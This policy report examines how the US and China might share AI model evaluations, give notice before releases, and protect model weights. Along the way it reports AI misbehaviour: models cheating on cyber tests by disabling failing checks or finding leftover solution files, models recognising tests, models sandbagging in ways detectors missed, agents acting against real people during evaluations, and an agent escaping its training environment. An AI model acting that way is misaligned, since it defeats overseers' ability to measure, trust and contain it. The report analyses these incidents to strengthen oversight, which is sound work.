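OpenAI made the decision in this case. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November with tighter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests, and kept a more permissive version for approved security users. AISI published its findings on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A foreign government that relied on this report would have learned about the test two weeks after the model went on sale.

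The test may not stay useful for long. The first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network, was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it did so only in April. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. If two governments took a year to agree on a particular test, it would probably be too easy by then. They would do better to agree on how to choose tests and when to replace them.

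### Four degrees of cooperation

Two governments could share their methods, run the same test at home, test each other's models, or test jointly. Each degree reveals something different.

| Degree | What each side reveals | What each side gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Its procedures, timetable and standards for keeping records | Better tests at home, and terms that both sides understand |
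| Running the same test at home | Scores, which show roughly how strong its models are | Comparable figures that it cannot check |
| Testing each other's models | Access to its models, and perhaps its test questions | Evidence that does not depend on the rival's word |
| Testing jointly | Its testers' prompts, tools and judgement, as well as the results | A result that both accept, or a known reason for disagreeing |

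The exchange of best practices that Bessent expected in November would be the first of these. Much of the material is already public. AISI offers Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, for free, and any Chinese laboratory can read the network's guidance. A private exchange would be useful for sharing what institutes do not publish, such as why they chose certain threat models and which of their own results they later distrusted.

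If each country runs the same test at home, it grades its own models. A laboratory could make its models look harmless by using poor prompts and truthfully reporting the low scores, or make them look strong by training them on the test questions. NAAIMES recommends that testers keep full logs of every run. These logs would help to settle doubts about the results, but they would also show other countries exactly how the testers elicit a model's abilities.

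Countries already test their rivals' models, but American testers have far easier access than Chinese testers. Anyone can test an open-weight Chinese model without permission, while Chinese testers can use the leading American models only through the developers' own services, with safeguards on. To make access equal, OpenAI would have to give Chinese officials a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that helps with hacking, which no American government is likely to allow.

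The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share access to models as well as findings, and later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to AISI. The two countries are close allies, long used to keeping each other's secrets, but rivals could begin with less sensitive work. They could both test the same year-old open-weight model and find out why their scores differed, without learning anything new about what the other can build.

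### The institutes' network

A wider group of governments has tested models together since November 2024, when they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The American member, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), promised to keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network (CAISI, 2026).

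In the first joint exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its academic knowledge, its tendency to make false statements about a text it was given, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise, in early 2025, tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages. The safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English, and people had to check the grading done by AI models.

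The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. AISI described it as an effort to improve methods for testing them, with tasks on fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. AISI published nothing about another network exercise in the following fifteen months. The members turned to written guidance and finished the first document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will pay particular attention to agents in the next round.

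These exercises used models that anyone could download and concentrated on method, so they put few secrets at risk. American and Chinese testers could run similar exercises much more easily than they could copy the Anglo-American tests of unreleased models. In the pilot, even friendly institutes running the same tests on the same model got different results and had to work out why, so a mismatch between American and Chinese results would not by itself be a sign of bad faith.

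### Tests of Chinese models, and Chinese tests

CAISI tests Chinese models without needing an invitation. Its latest evaluation, done with UK AISI, covered Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July, a few days before the planned weights release.

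The testers gave Kimi K3 two tasks. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets towards turning known flaws into working attacks. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The second task, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

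Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only a few of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. Foreign testers can test a model far more thoroughly if they wait for its weights to be released, but by then nobody can withdraw it.

Earlier evaluations also put Chinese models behind the American leaders, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. The previous open-weight leader in cyber skills, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of The Last Ones. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the most capable Chinese model at the time, but still behind the leading American models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier in general capability. AISI tested only cyber skills and found that GLM-5.2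 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Price further complicates the comparison. According to AISI figures reported by The Decoder, one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. A threshold based only on the success rate per attempt would not account for this difference.

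Estimating how many months China lags behind measures competition as much as danger. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models even measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's positions. Such reports invite CCTV's complaint about confusing security threats with technological rivalry. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a report that covered only dangerous capabilities and that CAISI had shown to the developer before publication.

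Chinese bodies run their own tests. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, published risk ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine medium risk and only four lower. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, noted that CAICT had found high risks in its tests but had anonymized most of the results. Foreign governments can therefore learn that Chinese testers are worried, but usually not which models worry them.

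The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, was more open. In July 2025 it published tests of named American and Chinese models on cyberattacks, biological threats and several other dangers, and concluded that none had crossed its red lines. Those models are now far behind the frontier, but the work shows that a Chinese institute can do roughly what CAISI does, at least with models it can access. The two institutions could compare their methods without sharing secrets.

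### Why a score can mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the American consultancy set the models to attack a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the task. The gap between the models disappeared once the testers added an inexpensive harness, software that organises a model's work and gives it tools. The first ranking had therefore measured the testers' setup as well as the models. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing budgets also changes how capable a model seems and how fast the whole frontier seems to move.

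NAAIMES treats elicitation as an experiment with rules. Testers try out prompts and settings on one set of questions, typically 70–80% of the total, and report results only from a separate set they did not look at while tuning. Otherwise they may fit the setup to the test and overstate the model's ability. Rivals could add a challenge round, in which the other side's experts propose better settings and the original testers run them. Even then, a low score is only a lower limit on the model's ability. AISI used the phrase "a floor, not a ceiling" to describe its Zero Energy results, in which the models succeeded every time.

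Models can also score too high by cheating. They may search for answers online, find a solution file left in the test environment, or disable a check that they are failing. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can cut off internet access, isolate the environment and scan the logs for shortcuts. A government that receives only a final score cannot tell whether the other side took any of these precautions.

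Some test questions are dangerous in themselves. A realistic test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains part of the instructions for making one, and a collection of unrepaired software flaws could be used in cyberattacks. The Canadian institute's approach, which AISI summarised for the network, is to disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold hazardous data and techniques for defeating safeguards. Keeping the questions secret also prevents developers from training models on them. However, it means that a rival cannot check the questions' quality. Two governments could reduce this problem by exchanging harmless sample questions and the qualifications of the people who wrote the rest.

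A test can cause harm directly. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding monitoring during the runs. If an American test of a Chinese model went wrong in the same way and reached a Chinese network, it would look like an attack. Shared rules for containing tests would therefore be useful even to governments that do not exchange test scores.

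Models can also recognise a test, and NAAIMES warns that they may then behave differently. Testers notice when a model writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but a model may recognise one without writing anything about it. Reading the reasoning may also become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

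Test awareness undermines propensity tests most, because a model that behaves well under observation may behave differently elsewhere. Capability tests are more robust, since a model cannot solve Zero Energy by pretending. But a model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In an AISI exercise, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another tried ten methods of detecting them. The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from weak ones. Briefly training a sandbagging model on a correct example of the task did restore its full ability, though such training sometimes also improved models that had hidden nothing. This is the best remedy for sandbagging, but it requires deep access to the model, which is the hardest kind of access to offer a rival.

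### Testing on protected hardware

A developer does not want a foreign tester to copy its model's weights, and the tester does not want the developer to see its test questions. Running the test on a computer that neither side can look inside could, in principle, solve both problems. Some processors encrypt the memory a program uses, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. They can also issue attestations, which are signed certificates containing a digital fingerprint of the running program.

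The two sides would first inspect the testing program together and record its fingerprint. The developer would then load its encrypted weights onto the machine, and the tester would load its encrypted questions. Once the processor had certified that it was running the agreed program and nothing else, each side would send the key to decrypt its own files. The model would answer the questions inside the protected memory, and the program would grade the answers and release only the agreed result, perhaps a single score.

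A developer could submit a weaker model than the one it sells, so the tester would need to compare the fingerprint of the submitted weights with one taken from the servers that customers use. A sealed test also hides the logs that testers check for cheating, misunderstood instructions and refusals. It would therefore suit a fixed set of questions much better than a test like Zero Energy, in which an agent works for many hours across a network.

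The basic components are on the market. Nvidia has sold AI chips with this kind of protection since 2023, and the non-profit OpenMined has run a trial with AISI and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, as a stand-in for a secret one. GPT-2 is far smaller than a frontier model, and the partners in the trial trusted each other.

Rivals would have to worry about physical attacks on the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could read the memory traffic of protected Intel and AMD servers and extract the keys that sign the certificates. They needed physical access to the machine, which a government hosting the test would have. China would also have to rely on certificates from American chip companies. A jointly guarded machine in a third country, with seals that show tampering, would reduce the risk of physical attack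 but not China's reliance on those companies. For now, the method is suitable for trials with old models and harmless questions.

### Two precedents

In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure nuclear explosions. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Soviet officials preferred to estimate the size of an explosion from seismic waves, while the Americans preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and record how fast the shock wave crushed it. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions at the test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. In 1990, the two governments agreed on verification rules that used both methods, and the treaty entered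 into force.

American and Chinese institutes could do something similar by choosing one model from each country and running both institutes' tests on both. They would learn how closely their tests agree before anything depended on the results. Unlike the size of an explosion, which is a physical quantity that measurement doesn't change, a model's score depends on the prompts, the budget and perhaps on whether the model detects that it is being tested. The institutes would need to repeat the comparison every few months, whereas the 1988 experiment settled a question of measurement for years.

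The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on chemical weapons, regularly tests laboratories by sending them samples to which an organiser has secretly added relevant chemicals. The laboratories have 15 days to identify the chemicals. A laboratory gets a lower grade if it misses one and fails if it reports one that is not there. It must do well in three tests in a row before it can analyse samples from real OPCW inspections, and must keep taking the tests afterwards. Laboratories in both the United States and China have qualified.

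For AI, a neutral organiser could take a public model, train it to hide a harmless but difficult skill, and send it to institutes in both countries without naming the skill. Each institute would report what it found, and the organiser would mark it down for missing the skill or for reporting skills the model didn't have. Neither government would have to reveal a secret model or a hazardous test question. Each would learn whether the other's testers can catch a model that is sandbagging (deliberately hiding its abilities), which AISI's own team could not reliably do.

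## Notice before a model is released

AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra only after the model was on sale. With release notification, a foreign government would learn of a powerful model days or weeks before its release. The government could then warn its hospitals and power companies, prepare its own tests, or ask questions.

Under a notification system, the developer can release a model on the planned date whether or not anyone has replied to its notice. An approval system instead requires the developer to wait for an authority's consent, so the authority can in effect block the release by never answering. Notices also differ from the safety reports that many developers publish with a new model, usually on release day. Anyone can read those reports, and the company chooses most of what to disclose in them.

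The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is for serious incidents, according to Bessent's description in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A release notice is sent when nothing has gone wrong and perhaps nothing will, so the governments would have to widen the channel before using it for ordinary releases.

### Which models need a notice

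Developers release new versions so often that a notice for every one would make the few important ones hard to spot. The governments therefore need a trigger, a measurable property that determines which models require notice.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate this total, known as training compute. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it.

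Take Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model that the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested in 2024. It has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the European threshold. By the same calculation, training DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which DeepSeek built R1, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A notification agreement that used the European threshold would not have covered R1, which alarmed investors and officials in Washington in January 2025. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but that requires a judgement about the individual model, and two rivals would find it harder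 to agree on a judgement than on a number.

The main advantage of using compute to trigger a notice is that the developer knows the figure before training begins. Tested capability is closer to what governments fear, but nobody knows it until the model has been built and properly tested. A capability trigger also rewards careless testing, because a company that does not look hard for hacking skill will find less to declare. Governments could use compute to decide which models a developer must test, and the test results to decide which of those need a notice. This would still miss an efficient model like R1 unless the compute threshold were well below Europe's.

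### Prediction accuracy as a trigger

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

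That is a proposal for limits, not for notices. But a notice needs a number that everyone can track, and perplexity might supply it. To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text of N tokens that it did not see in training and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

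overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Lower figures mean better prediction. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37% (e^−0.99) to 47% (e^−0.76).

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. That uncertainty is the best argument for including perplexity in a notice. A capability test finds only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, while a steep fall in perplexity would warn other governments that a model might have abilities nobody had looked for.

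Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but pointed out that perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as coding and learns from rewards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

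Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay under a limit. He fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

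These two worries matter less if the number triggers only a notice. A company has little reason to distort its training to avoid some paperwork, although it might do so to keep a strong model secret. The gap in what perplexity measures is just as serious for a notice as for a limit. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. A perplexity trigger would have produced hardly any notices during that period.

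Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes their perplexity per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's negative log probabilities add up to 130. If one model splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their averages per token will be 1.00 and 0.72. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes this difference, as long as both developers use the same text.

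Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily produce such a text, but they worry more about cheating. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to words that contain it. They would have auditors examine the developer's training methods and data to catch subtler tricks. American and Chinese developers will not open those to each other's auditors, so each side's perplexity figures would be self-reported.

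### What each government knows

A government can pass on only what it knows, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has a clear legal right to much information about most models.

The EU AI Act has the firmest rule. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or of learning that a model will cross it, so the Commission can learn of the model before training ends. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. But the Act does not cover a model that a company uses only for research and development before putting it on the market.

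Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the main process in the United States, which comes from an executive order of June 2026. National security agencies, together with CAISI, use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model". The order encourages, but does not require, developers of such models to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Because the benchmark is about cyberattacks, a model that was dangerous mainly in biology might not qualify. Because it is classified, an American official could not tell Beijing exactly why a model had triggered a notice.

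Companies may have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act, a bill requiring approval before release, would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It will lapse with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A similar successor would ensure that Washington knew about every advanced model before its release, which is more than it would need to know to give Beijing notice.

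China's rules for generative AI, which date from 2023 and are still titled "interim measures", require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering a service that could influence public opinion. In practice this works as approval, because a service cannot lawfully open to the public until the process is complete. The rules exempt research that the public in China cannot use. They apply to services and do not require a company to tell officials separately that it is about to post a model's weights. Much of the assessment also concerns forbidden content, so officials could know that a chatbot was about to launch without knowing how well the model behind it could hack.

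The Chinese government may soon learn more. EconoTimes reported in November that two ministries were proposing to add 23 AI technologies to the list of controlled exports, partly to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly.

American companies take part in the June process partly because they trust officials to keep their information secret. If Washington began sharing some of it with Beijing, a company could protest by withholding its next model, and the US government would know less than before. The order would need a clear rule on what officials may pass on, and developers would need to see that rule before they hand anything over.

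### The precedent of missile launches

On 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a land-based intercontinental missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice contains the planned date, the launch area and the area where the payload should land. For a submarine, the launch area is only a general part of the ocean. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay does not require a new one. The sender decides how large an impact area to declare and does not have to explain the purpose of the test.

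The agreement has lasted through very bad relations between the two countries. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, but said it would keep sending launch notices.

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a political commitment rather than a treaty, extends the idea to more than 140 states. Members promise advance notice of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, including the general class of vehicle, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction. They also promise to declare their missile policies each year. Austria passes the messages on to all members. The code sets no minimum notice period and has no inspectors, and members have kept to it less faithfully than Washington and Moscow have kept to the 1988 agreement. The United States sent no launch notices under the code in its early years, and Russia stopped sending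 its own in 2008 in protest.

China has not joined the code. It signed a standing agreement of this kind with Russia in 2009 but has none with the United States. In September 2024 it gave Washington some advance notice of an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific. The Pentagon welcomed the notice and asked for a regular arrangement. China is therefore willing to notify the United States when it chooses but has not accepted a duty to do so. A first notice about an AI model might come about in the same way.

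Notice of a missile test matters because an officer watching satellite data might otherwise mistake the test for an attack. Infrared satellites detect a missile's exhaust within about a minute of launch, so each side soon knows if the other has failed to give notice. Notice of a model release is useful for a different reason. It gives defenders time to prepare, and 24 hours is too little for that.

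Governments launch these missiles themselves, but companies release most frontier models, often in stages. OpenAI kept a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users, and other developers begin with a small group of testers. An agreement would have to name the stage that counts as release. If a company skips the notice, the other government will find out when the model goes on sale, too late to prepare, and it may never find out if the company uses the model only internally.

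### A sample notice

Suppose an American company, Northlight, plans to sell access to a model called Halcyon 4. Northlight tells the US government, which sends a notice to the Chinese government's contact office. A reasonable minimum would be two weeks' notice before release for a model that stays on the company's servers, and 30 days for open weights, since nobody can recall them. If a company gives American officials the full 30 days' access before release, they would still have about two weeks to finish the main tests before a two-week notice was due.

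| Field | Sample entry | Would the government fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Date and number | 4 March 2027, notice 3 of 2027 | Yes |
| Contact | A duty officer who answers at any hour | Yes |
| Developer and model | Northlight, Halcyon 4 | Yes, perhaps with a code name until the company announces it |
| Form of release | Paid access; no release of weights | Yes |
| Release window | 18 March to 1 April 2027 | Yes |
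| Reason for the notice | Hacking ability above the agreed level | Yes, if the level is not itself secret |
| Safeguards | Refuses high-risk hacking requests; monitors accounts | In general terms, without known ways round them |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 operations | As a range, not an exact figure |
| Test scores | Full results and testing methods | No |
| Log-perplexity | 0.71 | No, unless the company has already published it |
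| First internal use | 9 December 2026 | Probably not |
| Unrepaired software flaws found by the model | List of products and flaws | No |
| Military or intelligence users | Names of agencies | No |

The refusals are to be expected, because developers already withhold information from friendlier readers. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, had unusually close access to Anthropic in the autumn, but Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because that evidence could help other developers advance faster. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's perplexity figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and published them anyway. A company can choose to help its competitors in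 this way, but a government that disclosed such information would be making that choice for the company.

Even with the refusals, the Chinese government would learn the date, the type of danger and whom to call. It could acknowledge the notice, ask questions, warn the operators of important networks and prepare to test Halcyon 4 on the day it went on sale. The agreement should forbid it to publish the notice or show it to Chinese developers. The US government would not have to wait for a reply, and no reply would count as consent.

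### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to users on 23 October 2026. The company had removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. The weights became public on 4 November, as Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

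A 30-day rule for weights would have required a notice by 5 October, 18 days before anyone other than the company's testers could use the model. American officials would have learned that a much stronger hacking model was coming and would soon be impossible to withdraw. They could have pressed hospitals and utilities to install overdue software fixes, and had their own tests ready by 23 October. Without a notice, they had only the twelve days between that date and the release of the weights to prepare.

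Moonshot could have used a notice to tell American testers that it had removed hacking material, though the notice would not have stopped the release or made the model safer. The testers would want to know about the removal because anyone with the weights can train the model further and may recover part of the lost skill. Once the weights were public, the testers could have checked whether Moonshot had described the model honestly. This access makes open-weight models the easiest kind to verify.

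### A model that never goes on sale

A rule that requires notice only before release would not cover a model that is never released. A company might decide that a model is too dangerous or too valuable to sell, and instead use it internally to write code and design its successor. The model could still do harm abroad, as the break-ins by internal models that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July showed. Constantin also reports that an OpenAI agent broke out of its closed environment during training, and that in September the company responded by suspending work on its strongest models.

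The governments could instead require notice when a model above the threshold starts work outside the team that tests it. They would first need domestic rules requiring developers to report this to them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 partly does so by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European and Chinese rules largely exclude models used only internally, and the American order deals with access before release.

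Companies have begun to publish some information themselves. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's perplexity graph includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, so anyone in Beijing who read Pachocki's post learned that the model existed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it and monitor these measures. But the figures are hard to interpret. METR wrote that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about what much of the evidence meant.

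A foreign government has no way to check which models a company is using internally. Satellites can show that a data centre is large and busy, but not which model is running in it. At first, rival governments could probably manage only a periodic count, like the yearly declarations under the Hague Code. Each side would state how many models above an agreed level its companies were using internally, without naming them. A dishonest government could leave some out, and no commercial launch would later reveal them.

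### Proving later what a government declared

A cryptographic commitment would let a government withhold facts from a notice and later prove what it had recorded. The American office would write out the withheld fields, add a long random number, and run the text through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. It would put only that string in the notice in place of the withheld fields. A year later, when the figures had lost most of their value, it would reveal the text and the random number. The Chinese office would run them through the same function and compare the result with the string in the notice.

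With a sound hash function, nobody can work backwards from the string to the text, or find a different text that gives the same string. The random number protects short entries from guessing. Without it, if the text were only a log-perplexity between 0.50 and 0.99, Chinese analysts could instantly try all fifty possible values to two decimal places. If each field had its own random number, a government could reveal one field, such as the date of first internal use, and keep the rest secret.

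The developer could also supply a hash of the weights. If it later released the weights or let an inspector examine them, anyone with access to them could use the hash to confirm that they were the ones it had declared. After an accident, this check would settle whether the developer had secretly swapped one model for another.

A commitment proves that a statement existed on a certain date and has not been changed since, but not that it was true. It also cannot expose a model that nobody declared. It does make lying riskier, because the liar cannot change the story if a leak or an investigation later turns up the facts. The choice of hash function matters more than it did a year ago. Hashim and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after recent disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments that wanted commitments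 to last for years could use two unrelated hash functions, so that a weakness in one would not invalidate the proof.

### Espionage and the race to release

Intelligence officers will object that a notice would show the other side what to steal and when. For two weeks, a foreign intelligence service would know that a particular company held a finished model above the danger threshold. The objection is weaker for models about to go on sale, because spies already watch the leading companies closely and customers will soon see what the models can do. It is much stronger for internal models, which a rival might first learn about from the notice. A count without names would reveal less but would still show roughly how far each country's companies had got.

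A notice could also speed up the race. If Chinese officials told a Chinese developer that Halcyon 4 was coming on 18 March, the developer might cut its safety tests short to launch on the 17th. A ban on passing notices to companies would help, though neither government could be sure that the other obeyed it. A short notice period and a broad release window would give competitors less useful information, but defenders want a long period and a firm date. Governments would have to balance the defenders' needs against the risk of speeding up the race. Two weeks' notice and a broad window might suit a hosted model, which its developer can restrict if something goes wrong. For open weights, the defenders' need for time should count for more.

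Notices might also sometimes reduce the pressure to race. Once both sides trusted the system, the absence of a notice would indicate that no release was due in the next two weeks. A government could tell this to a developer tempted to rush because of a rumour about its rival. That would require partly relaxing the ban on sharing notices with companies, and several years of both sides giving notice honestly.

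## Protecting model weights from theft

A release notice is useful only while the developer controls who gets the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model the same day, sell it or post it online, leaving other governments no time to prepare. Model security is an awkward subject for American and Chinese officials because the most capable likely thief of either country's models is the other's government.

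### What a thief gains

A customer who uses GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's service gets only the model's answers. A thief who runs a copy of the weights on other hardware escapes all of OpenAI's controls on that service. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) noted that the thief can also remove the safety training. The thief could leave the cyber safeguards off permanently, as they were when AISI tested the model, run as many copies as the available chips allowed, and keep using them after OpenAI withdrew the original.

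Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of the training. Besides computing power, the thief would need to know the model's architecture (how its network is arranged), but RAND thought the thief might be able to work this out from the weights.

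Developers can also lose control of a model's abilities through open-weight release or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Better weight security would not prevent distillation, because it does not require access to the weights.

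| | Theft | Open-weight release | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others get | An exact copy | An exact copy | A different model that imitates some of the original's abilities |
| Who decides | The thief | The developer | Whoever collects the outputs, often against the developer's terms |
| Who has the result | The thief, and perhaps later everyone | Everyone | The developer of the imitation |
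| What would prevent it | Guarding the weights | A decision not to publish | Checks on accounts and limits on use |

Some cases fall between theft and release. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within days somebody had posted them online.

### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from the 2024 RAND study. The study drew on interviews with about thirty experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against one of these groups and includes the protections of all lower levels.

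| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every system they can find | Two-step login, basic access controls, the guards at a commercial data centre |
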